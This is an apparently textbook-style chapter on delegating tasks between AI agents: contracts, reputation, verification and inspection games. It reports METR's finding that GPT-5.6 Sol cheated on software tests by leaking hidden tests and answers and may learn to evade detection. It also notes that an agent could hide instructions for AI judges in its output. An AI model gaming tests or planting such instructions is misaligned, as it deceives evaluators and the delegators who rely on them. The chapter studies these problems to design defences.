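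A delegatee may put off withdrawing in the hope that the delegator will withdraw first and pay the penalty. If the delegator does the same, the contract can survive even though both would be better off if either withdrew. Sandholm and Lesser prove that allowing withdrawal for a penalty can still benefit both sides. For example, if the delegatee's outside offers have an upper limit and the delegator has some chance of finding a price below what the delegatee expects to earn elsewhere, then for any fully binding contract, there is one with penalties that is better for both.

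The penalties don't have to be exactly right. In the same example, if the delegator's penalty is so high that the delegator never withdraws, any penalty for the delegatee between 2.5 and about 34 leaves both better off than having no contract. In *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, Sandholm and Zhou (1999) find that in some cases different procedures for withdrawing produce the same total benefit on average, if the parties choose the best price and penalties for each procedure. This no longer holds if the agents care about risk as well as the average benefit, as A does when its owner limits how much it may lose.

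These results assume that both sides know how likely the various outside offers are. Sandholm and Lesser also keep each penalty fixed over time, though they mention that it could rise. They see an advantage in letting an agent accept a job after only a rough calculation and withdraw later if a closer look shows that it can't do the job. This speeds up bidding, but it also makes acceptance weaker evidence that the delegatee can do the job. A delegator with a tight deadline may therefore prefer a higher penalty.

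### Commitment records for language models

In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) build on the idea of social commitments and test it with language models. Under their mechanism, RCM, an agent that delegates a task opens a commitment record, which specifies the task, tracks its state and assigns responsibilities to both agents. The specification names the parties and the outcome, and sets the starting condition, completion test, permissions, budget and timing. It also has a version number, so the agent taking on the task can't accept terms that the delegating agent has since changed.

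If the work goes well, the record passes through five states:

| State | When it applies | Delegator's responsibility | Delegatee's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The delegator has proposed the task | Manage the request and negotiate the terms | None yet; it can accept, decline or propose changes |
| Agreed | The delegatee has accepted the current version | Monitor the agreement | Start once the agreed condition holds, and report important changes |
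| Detached | The condition for starting holds | Monitor, and intervene if something threatens the outcome | Begin the work |
| Executing | The delegatee has reported that it has started | Continue monitoring and check the submitted result | Do the work, report progress and problems, and submit the result with evidence |
| Discharged | The delegator has verified that the result passes the completion test | None | None |

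A commitment can also end in other ways. If the delegator verifies that the delegatee did not deliver a result when it was due or broke a condition, it records the commitment as violated and may look for a replacement. The delegator can also cancel the commitment if the terms allow, or release the delegatee without recording a violation. If the matter is still unresolved when the deadline passes or the agreement's period of validity ends, the commitment expires.

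An agent may not start work on a task that has only been requested, or reopen one that the delegator has discharged. A weak submission is not in itself a violation, because the delegatee may still be able to improve it. These rules settle some of the disagreements that promise theory leaves open, but they do so by making the delegator's judgement official. They also don't let the delegatee pay to withdraw. If it receives a better offer after agreeing, it can ask the delegator to revise the terms or release it, or it can leave and have the delegator record a violation.

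#### What the tests measured

Nguyen and colleagues compared RCM with ten other methods for organising teams of agents. Some used designed roles or a central organiser, others relied on broadcasts or debate among equals, and others learned how to arrange the work. Each team had 16 agents, all running either the small model Qwen3-4B or GPT-5.4. Two of the tests, Claw-Eval and Claw-Eval-Live, involved practical tasks such as using business services. The researchers divided the tools among the agents so that none could complete these tasks alone. AIME25 tested mathematics and HumanEval tested programming, and neither required the agents to interact.

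| Test | Model | RCM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 44.3 |
| Claw-Eval | GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 66.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 59.5 |
| Claw-Eval-Live | GPT-5.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 |
| AIME25 | Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 36.7 |
| AIME25 | GPT-5.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| HumanEval | GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98.5 |

RCM also came first on HumanEval with Qwen3-4B. Its largest lead was 18.7 points, on Claw-Eval with the smaller model. With GPT-5.4, it tied for first on AIME25 and came 1.5 points behind the best method on HumanEval. Its 1.9-point lead on Claw-Eval-Live with Qwen3-4B is about as large as the variation between its three runs, so it may be due to chance.

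The researchers also gave each method a responsibility score for its Claw-Eval runs with GPT-5.4. The score is the average of four measures:

- the share of tool or system failures that an agent reported (RCM: 100%);
- the share of failures after which an agent changed what it was doing (99.0%);
- the share of those changes that fixed or got round the failure (67.0%);
- the average completion score for the tasks (65.4%).

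RCM scored 82.8, 10.2 points more than AgentVerse, the next best method. AgentVerse reported and reacted to nearly as many failures, but only 40.6% of its changes worked, so most of RCM's lead came from better repairs.

A quarter of this score is task completion, so it is bound to correlate somewhat with performance on the same tasks. But that overlap doesn't explain RCM's lead, because averaging only the other three measures increases the lead to about 11.3 points. A more serious weakness is that each method's percentages are based on its own failures. A team that tries fewer tools may meet fewer or easier failures, so the percentages don't compare responses to the same problems.

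Nguyen and colleagues then removed parts of the mechanism to see which ones mattered. With GPT-5.4, the Claw-Eval score fell from 72.8 to 50.4 without explicit responsibilities for the delegatee, and to 60.4 without explicit responsibilities for the delegator. It fell to 56.6 without the commitment states and to 46.7 without the rules for messages. These drops suggest that a bare request would not have worked as well as a managed agreement.

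But much of the advantage also depended on RCM's normal practice of giving a new task to every agent at once. When the researchers gave it only to the most relevant agent, the score fell to 61.5, below AgentVerse's 66.5. A company's agent that has to find help with its own task starts in a position closer to that single agent's, so the main result may overstate how much commitment records would help it.

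In a separate test, the researchers also used RCM's monitoring method to detect harmful sequences of actions. With it, a small Qwen model detected 81.7% of them, up from 15.3%, though the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 77.6% to 67.3%. In another test, RCM with GPT-5.4 was better than OpenAI's o3 at identifying which agent had caused a failure and where. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.4 without RCM in that test, so the newer model may account for some of the improvement.

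The agents in a team shared a mission, and none had another customer or a payoff of its own. The experiments therefore test coordination much more than willingness under conflicting interests. In the translation example, RCM would let A record B's late withdrawal as a violation, but B would still gain 40 by leaving. A and B could add a withdrawal penalty to the terms of the record. Someone other than A would then need to apply the completion test, because A could reject a good translation and claim back its fee plus 120.

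## Choosing a delegatee by its record and its own reports

A withdrawal penalty or a commitment record protects A after it has chosen B. Before choosing, A has to estimate how likely each candidate is to deliver. It can look at what each candidate has done before, or ask each one about its chances. Records can mislead, and candidates have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

### Estimating reliability from past jobs

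Suppose B has done ten similar translations and eight were usable. The simplest estimate of its reliability is 0.8, but the same method would give an agent with one success in one job a perfect score. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimated reliability = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

Statisticians call this a beta estimate. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Updating that assumption with the trial results produces a beta distribution, and the formula gives that distribution's average. B's estimate is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75, and a newcomer with no record gets 0.5.

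In the original translation example, A should hire B only if the chance of success is above 0.8, so eight successes in ten are not quite enough. Nine in ten would be, and so would four in a row. The distribution also shows how uncertain each estimate is:

| Record | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 8 successes in 10 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 80 successes in 100 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

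This helps because the degree of trust doesn't distinguish a guess from a well-founded estimate. A can ignore the last column if it cares only about the average result of one job. But the column matters when A is considering a paid trial, because a trial can change A's mind much more easily about an agent with ten past jobs than about one with a hundred.

### Scoring more than success

A usable translation can still arrive late or cost more than agreed. Griffiths (2005), in *Task Delegation using Experience-Based Multi-Dimensional Trust*, therefore has each delegator keep four separate scores for every agent it deals with: success, cost, timeliness and quality. Each score lies between 0 and 1. It starts at a value that depends on how optimistic the delegator is, rises when a job meets the delegator's expectations and falls when it doesn't. If T is the current score and ω a weight that the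 delegator chooses, the change is

ωT(1 − T)

in either direction, though the weights for good and bad results can differ. Without new evidence, every score gradually drifts back to its starting value, because an agent's resources may have changed since the last job.

Under this rule, a failure barely lowers an excellent score. With a weight of 0.5, a failure lowers a score of 0.5 by 0.125 but a score of 0.95 by only about 0.024, and a score of 1 doesn't fall at all. Griffiths leaves the choice of rule to the system's designer, and a delegator with a lot to lose would want one that penalizes failure more.

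To choose an agent, the delegator combines the scores with the cost and quality that each agent advertises. It sorts the trust scores into bands, so that a difference between 0.5 and 0.50001 doesn't decide anything, then raises each factor to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. Griffiths gives this example, with ten bands:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
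| Advertised cost | 8 | 10 |
| Advertised quality, out of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Trust in success | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Trust in cost | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Trust in timeliness | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Trust in quality | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Overall, with nearly equal weights | 6.74 | 5.41 |
| Overall, with more weight on cost and quality | 5.97 | 6.12 |

So the same records can serve a delegator whose priorities change. But in the last row the delegator chooses an agent with a score of only 0.42 for success, because its other scores make up for it. A, which loses 80 if the translation fails, should rule out such an agent before comparing anything else. A also can't use these scores as probabilities in its earlier calculations, because Griffiths treats them as comparative values, so a score of 0.93 doesn't mean a 93% chance.

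Griffiths tested the method in a simulation of 30 agents that shared computers and generated 500 tasks each. In a population of reliable and unreliable agents, choosing by price led to 3,902 failures, choosing by advertised quality to 1,313, and choosing at random to fewer than 600. Choosing by advertised quality also produced the lowest quality, while multi-dimensional trust with enough bands produced about 30% higher quality than the alternatives. These results are partly due to the simulation's setup, in which unreliable agents tended to advertise high quality. Separate trust scores reduced failures no more than a single general score did, but they were more flexible and spread the work among more agents. With a single score, one agent typically got all of it.

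### What a record can show about willingness

Each of Griffiths's scores covers both competence and disposition, so none separates an agent that can't do good work from one that doesn't bother. Griffiths sets the agents' motives aside. *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, by Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, comes closer to the distinction with two figures. An agent's perceived helpfulness is the share of requests it accepts, and its expertise is how often it succeeds after accepting. These figures separate refusals from failures, but an agent that accepts every job and then makes little effort will score high on helpfulness and low on expertise, even if it could do the work well.

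In *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures*, Zhang and de Weerdt hold that nobody can distinguish an intentional failure from an accidental one. That seems right for a single bad translation judged only by its result. A longer record may reveal more if it includes the terms of each job. Suppose customers prepaid for five of B's ten jobs and paid on delivery for the other five, and B's only two failures were on prepaid jobs. This might mean B slacks once it has the money. If both failures had instead involved shipping contracts, lack of skill would be the more likely cause.

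Ten jobs are too few to show whether B is less reliable when prepaid. If the two failures had fallen at random, both would have been prepaid jobs about 22% of the time. Prepaid jobs may also involve different kinds of work from the others, which would make the comparison unfair to B. Still, A should check that a record comes from jobs on similar terms, because an agent may behave differently in a new situation, as Claude Fable 5 did with live partners in Malenfant's game.

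### Sharing records

A will rarely have its own experience of every candidate, so it would benefit from other delegators' records. Those delegators may prefer to keep their records private. Griffiths points out that praising a good agent can make it harder to hire, because others will give it more work.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, which is an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, for which each delegator sets its own threshold depending on the task. They describe three ways of recording reputation:

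- A ledger that nobody can alter afterwards lists each task, whether the agent completed it, what resources it used, whether it met the deadline and constraints, and how the delegator judged the result.
- In a web of trust, other agents issue signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents.
- Behavioural measures score how the agent works, including how clear and sound its explanations are and whether it follows safety rules.

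The ledger prevents later tampering, but an entry can be false from the start. A credential is only as reliable as the agent that issued it. Behavioural measures could reveal the most about willingness, since they might show whether B compared the translation with the original. But an agent that benefits from a high score may learn to write reassuring explanations. Tomašev and colleagues propose all three methods but don't test them.

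A shared record also gives an agent a reason to behave well. In the original example, B gains 20 by taking the money and doing nothing instead of working carefully. If every later job would earn it 10, B comes out ahead by cheating only if it loses fewer than two jobs because of the bad entry. This gives an agent that expects hundreds of customers a strong incentive to work carefully, but it gives no incentive to an agent whose owner plans to shut it down after this job.

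### How records mislead

#### Newcomers and new names

The estimate of 0.5 for a newcomer is too low for A to hire it, and if every delegator reasons as A does, the newcomer will never get a record. Delegators can avoid this by giving newcomers jobs where little is at stake. Tomašev and colleagues suggest strict limits on the value of transactions, along with mandatory oversight, for agents that have not yet earned trust. In the simulations by Frasheri and colleagues, agents try everyone once before relying on past experience, and after that they still choose at random 40% of the time.

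A generous starting estimate for newcomers benefits agents that change their names. If B has succeeded in only two jobs out of ten, its estimate is 0.25, and it can double that by registering again under a new name. A lower starting estimate would remove the advantage but make it harder for honest newcomers to find work. With Griffiths's scores, B wouldn't need a new name, because a bad score fades as readily as a good one if nobody hires B for a while.

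Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a cryptographic identifier and sign its messages with it. A signature can prove that two messages came from the same identity, but an owner could still have several identities. A system would have to make new identities costly, perhaps by requiring a deposit, or tie each identity to a legally registered company.

#### Easy jobs and false ratings

Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose B has translated 98 price lists correctly and failed at both of the shipping contracts it attempted. Its estimated success rate is about 0.97 overall but 0.25 for shipping contracts. Keeping a separate record for each kind of work would reveal the difference, but each record would contain less evidence.

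Besides knowing how difficult B's earlier jobs were and whether it succeeded, A needs to know how much B could have gained by cheating on them. An agent might do a hundred small jobs honestly because cheating would gain it almost nothing, and then keep the fee for a large one without doing the work.

Records that rely on other agents' ratings are also open to fraud. If B's owner creates 20 fake customers and each reports a success, B's estimate rises from 0.75 to about 0.91. A competitor that hires B five times and falsely reports a failure each time would lower it from 0.75 to about 0.53. Tomašev and colleagues list both attacks among the threats to a market of agents. Requiring proof of payment for each rating makes fraud more expensive but doesn't stop it, since an owner that pays itself loses little more than the transaction fees.

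#### A new model under an old name

B's owner can replace the language model behind B without changing B's name. B's record would then describe a system that no longer does the work. Human firms have a similar problem when a good translator leaves, but an AI company can replace all of its agents in an afternoon. The owner also has a motive to do this, because it can switch to a cheaper model and still get work for some time on the better model's reputation.

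Suppose B succeeded in 95 of 100 jobs with its old model, so A estimates its success rate at about 0.94, but the new model succeeds only half the time. On average, it takes 48 more jobs for the estimate to fall to 0.8, and about 24 of them will have failed. If A counted only the latest 20 jobs, the estimate would typically fall below 0.8 after six jobs with the new model. The shorter record reacts faster, but it also makes it easier for a few unlucky results to make a good agent look unreliable.

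Ideally, A would know when B's model changes. Tomašev and colleagues describe secure hardware that lets a delegator confirm remotely that an agent is running the correct, unmodified code. They propose it for protecting sensitive data, but the same check could tie B's record to a particular version of its model. This would be harder if B rented its model from another company, because B might not know which version it was using.

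If a new agent runs the same model version as 50 agents with good records, A has some evidence of its ability. A knows much less about its willingness, because the new agent has a different owner and perhaps different instructions.

### Paying for an honest estimate

B's owner may know from its own tests how often B succeeds, even if B has no public record, so A could ask. But if A hires whichever agent claims the highest chance of success and pays it a fixed fee for succeeding, every agent whose costs are low enough has a reason to claim certainty. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) gives this as an example of a rule that fails, and constructs one that makes honest reporting each agent's best strategy.

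Under their rule, each candidate reports its cost and its chance of success. The delegator uses these to calculate the expected surplus from hiring each one:

surplus = chance of success × value of success − cost

It hires the candidate with the highest surplus and pays it, once the result is known,

payment = value actually produced − highest surplus among the other candidates

Suppose a successful translation is worth 100 to A and, unlike in the original example, a failed one does no further damage. B succeeds with probability 0.65 at a cost of 20, so its surplus is 45. C succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 35, so its surplus is 55 and it should get the job. B could get the job instead by claiming a success probability of 0.8, which would raise its apparent surplus to 60.

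| | Both are honest and C wins | B exaggerates and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus of the losing candidate | 45 | 55 |
| Payment to the winner if it succeeds | 55 | 45 |
| Payment to the winner if it fails | −45 | −55 |
| Average payment to the winner | 45 | 10 |
| Winner's cost | 35 | 20 |
| Winner's average profit | 10 | −10 |

B would lose 10 on average by exaggerating, so it does better to tell the truth and earn nothing. C has no reason to understate its chance either. If it claimed only 0.75, its apparent surplus would fall to 40 and it would lose a job worth 10 to it.

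The rule works because a winner's report doesn't affect what it is paid. The report only determines whether it wins, and winning is profitable exactly when its true surplus is higher than the best surplus the others report. In effect, C buys the task from A for 45 and keeps the 100 if it succeeds. A ends with 45 either way, so C bears all the risk.

This also gives C a reason to do the work. If C took the job and did nothing, it would save 35 but have to pay A 45, whereas working earns it an average profit of 10. Porter and colleagues mainly study agents that try their best and sometimes fail, but they argue that many of their results also hold when agents can fail on purpose.

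#### What the rule requires

The penalty for failure is essential. If A paid the winner 45 for success and charged nothing for failure, B would gain about 9 on average by exaggerating to win the job. Deterring B would require it to have at least about 26 at stake, which limited liability may rule out. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that fines may be undesirable and say they don't know how to minimise the risk to the agents. They also assume that agents care only about average profit. An owner that couldn't survive a loss of 45 might decline the job even though it would profit on average.

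If C honestly believes that it succeeds 90% of the time but the true rate is 60%, it will lose 20 on average. A still gets its 45, so C's owner bears the loss and has a reason to test C properly. A newcomer can compete on the same terms as an established agent if it has the money to cover a failure.

As with withdrawal penalties, A mustn't be the only judge of success, because A would gain 100 by calling a good translation a failure and using it anyway.

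Porter and colleagues also describe a rule with smaller losses, for when the delegator can verify each agent's actual cost afterwards. It reimburses the winner's cost and gives every candidate, chosen or not, a small share of the resulting surplus. With a 10% share each, B would receive 5.5 on average if C did the work and 4.5 if B did it, so B would want C to win. C would gain 6.5 from success and lose 3.5 from failure. A would now average 44, but it would lose 28 if C failed. The rule also requires A to check another company's computing costs, which it usually can't do.

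The original rule becomes less attractive when A needs several agents to succeed. In one of Porter and colleagues' examples, two tasks are worth 3 together and nothing alone, and two agents can each do one of them for certain and at no cost. Because the whole value would disappear if either agent were missing, the delegator must pay each of them 3 under the rule, for a net loss of 3. Porter and colleagues prove that when tasks combine in this way, no rule can always choose the best allocation while also making honesty each agent's best strategy, whatever the others report, and keeping both the agents and the delegator from losing on average.

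Zhang and de Weerdt study tasks that depend on one another when agents may fail deliberately. In their example, one agent gains 10 if both steps of a plan are completed. The first step costs it 8, and another agent can do the second at a cost of 1. A standard payment rule pays the second agent 2 before it starts, so it earns 1 by doing its step and 2 by skipping it. Paying after the result is known would remove this incentive to skip the step. But Zhang and de Weerdt show that with dependent tasks and deliberate failures, no rule that chooses the most valuable plan can make honesty each agent's best choice regardless of what the others do.

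One proposal is to fine an agent that fails at least as much as it could have gained, and to compensate the agents it harmed. Honesty is then each agent's best choice as long as the others are honest too. But because the rule treats every detected failure as deliberate, an honest agent would pay the same fine for an accident.

### How a delegatee decides whom to help

A delegatee can keep records too. B may want to know whether A has paid its earlier contractors or returned their favours before it does any work for A. Frasheri and colleagues simulated this kind of choice among agents that helped one another without payment. Each agent's probability of accepting a request depended on factors such as its battery level, skills and recent performance. The researchers then added the asker's past helpfulness and the population's average helpfulness to these factors.

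An agent with the new rule becomes more willing to help an asker that has usually helped it, even if most other agents are selfish. If both the asker and the population have been unhelpful, the probability of helping can fall to 0.1. An unhelpful asker in a mostly helpful population gets a few more chances to improve before the agent largely stops helping it.

Frasheri and colleagues ran simulations with 10 and 30 agents, each of which needed help with about a fifth of its tasks. A helpful agent among selfish ones at first spent most of its effort on their tasks, but with the new rule it worked mainly on its own tasks. A selfish agent among helpful ones could exploit them only until they had enough experience of it, which took longer in the larger group, where it had more agents to exploit. In one version, the selfish agent adapted by becoming more helpful and then completed more of the tasks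 it needed help with.

These results are averages of three runs with only two types of agent, so they show that the rule can limit exploitation but not how well it would work in a real market. The rule also measures helpfulness by the requests an agent accepts, so an agent could protect its standing by accepting every request and doing the work badly. Frasheri and colleagues suggest combining helpfulness with expertise.

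Their earlier simulations show that an agent can also be too willing. In these simulations, an agent that accepted a request permanently dropped its current task. When few tasks required help, willing agents completed more of those tasks. But when every task required help, the agents interrupted one another so often that they completed only about 30% of their tasks, roughly what they would have managed alone. If a delegator picks the most willing agent, that agent may therefore abandon the job as soon as another agent asks for help.

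In populations split evenly between helpful and selfish agents, the helpful ones completed more tasks on average than the selfish ones. They completed fewer than when nearly all agents were helpful, partly because they still sent some requests to selfish agents. Frasheri and colleagues suggest that helpful agents should choose one another more carefully, though this could make it even harder for a newcomer to get its first job.

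## Checking the work and limiting what the delegatee can do

Even if B has an excellent record, it may do careless work on the job A gives it, so A may want to check. Falcone and Castelfranchi use "control" to mean monitoring another agent's work and stepping in when it goes wrong. The more control A has over B, the less it needs to trust B. But A must then trust whatever does the checking, such as its own test program or another company's agent. A also needs time to act on the result, because finding a fault too late to fix it only helps with later jobs.

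Control can also change B's conduct. B may work more carefully because it expects a check, or it may neglect whatever A doesn't check, as can happen with bonuses for easily measured results. Among people, close supervision can signal distrust and weaken commitment.

### How often to check

Suppose A holds the fee of 30 until B has delivered and A has done any checking it wants. A pays nothing if it finds careless work and pays in full otherwise. Careless work saves B 10, and we assume for now that a check always reveals it. B doesn't know in advance which jobs A will check.

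If A checks with probability p, careless work costs B an average of 30p in lost fees. B therefore has no reason to be careless once 30p is at least 10, which means that A has to check at least one job in three. If B also deposits 20 and forfeits it when A catches it, B has 50 at stake, and one job in five is enough. In general:

chance of a check ≥ saving from careless work ÷ (fee + deposit)

Real checks miss things. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for this with λ, the probability that an inspection catches a violation. A has to divide the required frequency by λ:

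| What B might do | Chance that a check catches it | Checks needed without a deposit | Checks needed with a deposit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work carelessly | 100% | 1 job in 3 | 1 job in 5 |
| Work carelessly | 60% | 5 jobs in 9 | 1 job in 3 |
| Work carelessly | 25% | Not even every job is enough | 4 jobs in 5 |
| Send an old translation and do no work | 100% | 2 jobs in 3 | 2 jobs in 5 |

A check may also reject careful work. If it catches careless work 60% of the time but rejects careful work 10% of the time, A has to check two thirds of the jobs without a deposit, or two fifths with one. The deposit makes wrongful rejections rarer but increases B's loss from each one, so a careful B loses an average of 2 per job either way. This reduces its profit from 10 to 8.

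The formula seems to favour enormous stakes and very rare checks. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* studies delegators that commit in advance to random inspection, and finds that in some cases no best contract exists. The delegator can always get closer to the ideal result by promising a larger payment and making it less often, so the payments grow without limit while the chance of receiving one approaches zero. No real delegator could afford such a contract, and even a slightly risk-averse agent would refuse it.

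### The temptation to stop checking

If A's checks make B always careful, every check costs A money and finds nothing, so A would do better to stop. But if B expects A to stop, B would do better to be careless, which gives A a reason to check again.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather. Someone deciding whether to go out can rely on the probability of rain, because their plans don't affect it. But the police respond to how often people speed, so a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting them as fixed.

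To see what happens to A and B, suppose a check costs A 9 and leaves it enough time to do the translation itself. Careful work is always correct and careless work is correct half the time. If A pays for careless work and relies on it, A ends with 70 or −80, an average of −5. If A catches it, A keeps the fee, does the work itself and ends with 40, less the cost of the check. A's average results are:

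| | B works carefully | B works carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 61 | 31 |
| A doesn't check | 70 | −5 |

Catching careless work is worth 45 to A, so a check is worth its cost of 9 only if B is careless at least one time in five. B, as before, is careful only if A checks at least one time in three. In equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, B is careless in exactly one job in five and A checks exactly one in three. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the general rule:

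- violation rate = cost of an inspection ÷ inspector's gain from catching a violation
- inspection rate = violator's gain ÷ punishment

Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs, so a deposit's effect depends on who receives it when B forfeits it. If B's forfeited 20 goes to a third party, A needs to check only one job in five, but B is still careless 20% of the time. If A receives the 20, catching careless work is worth 65 to A, and B's rate of carelessness falls to about 14%. Reducing the cost of a check to 4.5 would also help, lowering the rate from 20% to 10%.

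These exact rates assume perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise. Two companies that deal with each other only once are unlikely to arrive at them, and B may not know what a check costs A. But the temptation to stop checking doesn't depend on the exact rates.

A averages only 55 per job in equilibrium. If A could commit to checking slightly more than a third of the jobs, B would always be careful and A would average about 67. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes how an inspector can make such a commitment with a roulette wheel or another random device whose probabilities the other side can verify. In a game Maschler analysed, the other side then always obeys the rules while the inspector has inspections left, so A shouldn't let B find out when A has used its last check. Two software agents could each submit a sealed random number before delivery and let the two numbers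 together determine whether A checks.

Giving the inspector stronger incentives to enforce the rules is a less reliable solution. In *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, Andreozzi (2004) finds that such incentives make violations more frequent in a version of the game where the inspector moves first. A bonus for every fault found could therefore lead to more violations.

### What different checks establish

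A can inspect the finished translation or monitor the work in progress. Tomašev and colleagues consider monitoring essential for long or critical tasks, and for those where the method matters as much as the result. But B's owner may refuse to show its logs, which could reveal trade secrets or other customers' data. For the finished result, they list four kinds of verification:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
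|---|---|---|
| Direct test | The result passes the delegator's own tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Third-party audit | An outside checker accepts the result | Whether the checker was competent, careful and independent |
| Cryptographic proof | A particular program produced this output from this input | Whether that program does the job well |
| Agreement among judges | Most of the judges reached the same verdict | Whether they share a mistake, or looked properly |

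Direct tests are cheapest for simple faults. A program can compare the dates, amounts and names in the two versions of the contract for almost nothing. Checking whether a liability clause has kept its legal effect may take a second translation or a lawyer, and could easily cost more than B's fee. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this rising cost in a model of workers who hand tasks to AI and then check the output. In the model, small changes in how reliably workers can check may abruptly change how much they delegate and verify. Sreenivas and Larson considered only free or fixed-cost checks, so their contracts may look better than they are for work that needs a lawyer's review.

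A third-party auditor can help when A lacks the expertise to check B's work. But A is then delegating the check, and the auditor, like B, saves effort by being careless. A can occasionally send the auditor a translation with deliberate errors to see whether it finds them. An auditor that depends on B's owner for business also has a reason to approve B's work.

Cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a human or AI checker. A zero-knowledge proof lets B show that it ran an agreed program correctly on the contract without revealing the data it used. This would address A's earlier worry that B might secretly run a cheaper model. The proof wouldn't show that the translation is right, since a correctly run program can still translate badly.

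Such proofs require extra computation, but an auditor doesn't need one for every request. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes proving a small random sample of the requests sent to a language-model provider. In its example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and auditing one of those requests detects the cheating only 1% of the time, with no false alarms. Auditing about 3,000 requests still gives a 95% chance of catching the provider. That number doesn't depend on how many requests the provider handles, so the extra computation is negligible for a service with billions of requests a day. A customer with one contract would have to rely on someone else to run the audit.

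For results that no program can check, Tomašev and colleagues suggest using several judges and paying those who agree with the majority. The hope is that each judge will report the truth because it expects the others to. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time, and make independent mistakes, produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. Three copies of one model may make the same mistakes, and then the majority is no more accurate than a single judge. The payment rule also rewards judges who all approve everything without reading it. And B could hide instructions to the judges in its translation, which might fool every copy of the same model at once.

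#### Settling disputes

Tomašev and colleagues propose a way to keep A from being the only judge of the result. A smart contract, a program that releases money under agreed conditions, would hold the fee and B's deposit. It would pay B unless A challenged the work within a fixed period and put up a matching deposit. If an automatic procedure couldn't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide it.

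Suppose both deposits are 20 and the winner takes the loser's. When A challenges a good translation, it gains 50 if the panel rules wrongly and loses 20 if the panel rules correctly. False challenges are therefore unprofitable only if the panel is right more than about 71% of the time. If A discovers an error after the challenge period ends, it can no longer recover its money this way, though the error would still lower B's reputation.

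### Cheating on the test

A delegatee may find it easier to pass a check than to do the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

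The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what Sol can do. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Any cheating that METR missed would inflate the model's score. But a delegator that checked only whether the tests passed would have got a figure more than 20 times the standard estimate. If it paid for each pass, it would also have rewarded the cheating.

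Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate, so A should tell B plainly which shortcuts it forbids. A should also keep its tests and reference answers on a system that B can't reach. A lower detected rate in a later model wouldn't necessarily mean that the model cheats less. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and warns that future models may have learned to avoid detection.

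METR's work also shows why an auditor's independence matters. OpenAI had to approve the post before METR published it. METR says this didn't change its conclusions but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

Checks are easier to design before the work starts. Tomašev and colleagues describe "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome would be too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part suits an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

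A could ask B for the contract's dates and amounts in one file, its defined terms in another, and then the translated clauses. A program can check the first file against the original and the second against A's glossary. It can also confirm that every clause is present and uses the agreed terms. A competent reader still has to check the legal meaning of each clause, but has less to do.

Checking each part separately doesn't guarantee that the whole is correct. If each of 20 clauses has an independent 1% chance of containing an error that the checks miss, the contract has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. Two clauses can also each be accurate but contradict each other, so A still needs a check of the complete document.

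This approach works less well for some tasks. The quality of a logo is partly a matter of taste, and splitting the job into colours and shapes doesn't change that. Open-ended research is hard to divide in advance because the useful questions emerge along the way. Errors in legal or strategic advice may not show until long after the payment. For such tasks, a delegator can bring in a human judge, choose an agent it trusts more, or do the task itself. Splitting also adds work, since A has to write and check more specifications. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, low-risk tasks the overhead may exceed the value of delegating.

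### Asking the delegatee how sure it is

A could save on checks by asking B how confident it is in each translation and checking only when the answer is below, say, 0.8. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, examine this kind of arrangement. They consider an agent that values acting without supervision and also loses points for inaccurate confidence reports. They prove that it can't do all three of the following if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the approval threshold:

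- always choose the most useful action (helpfulness);
- always report its exact chance of success (calibration);
- always receive approval to act alone (autonomy).

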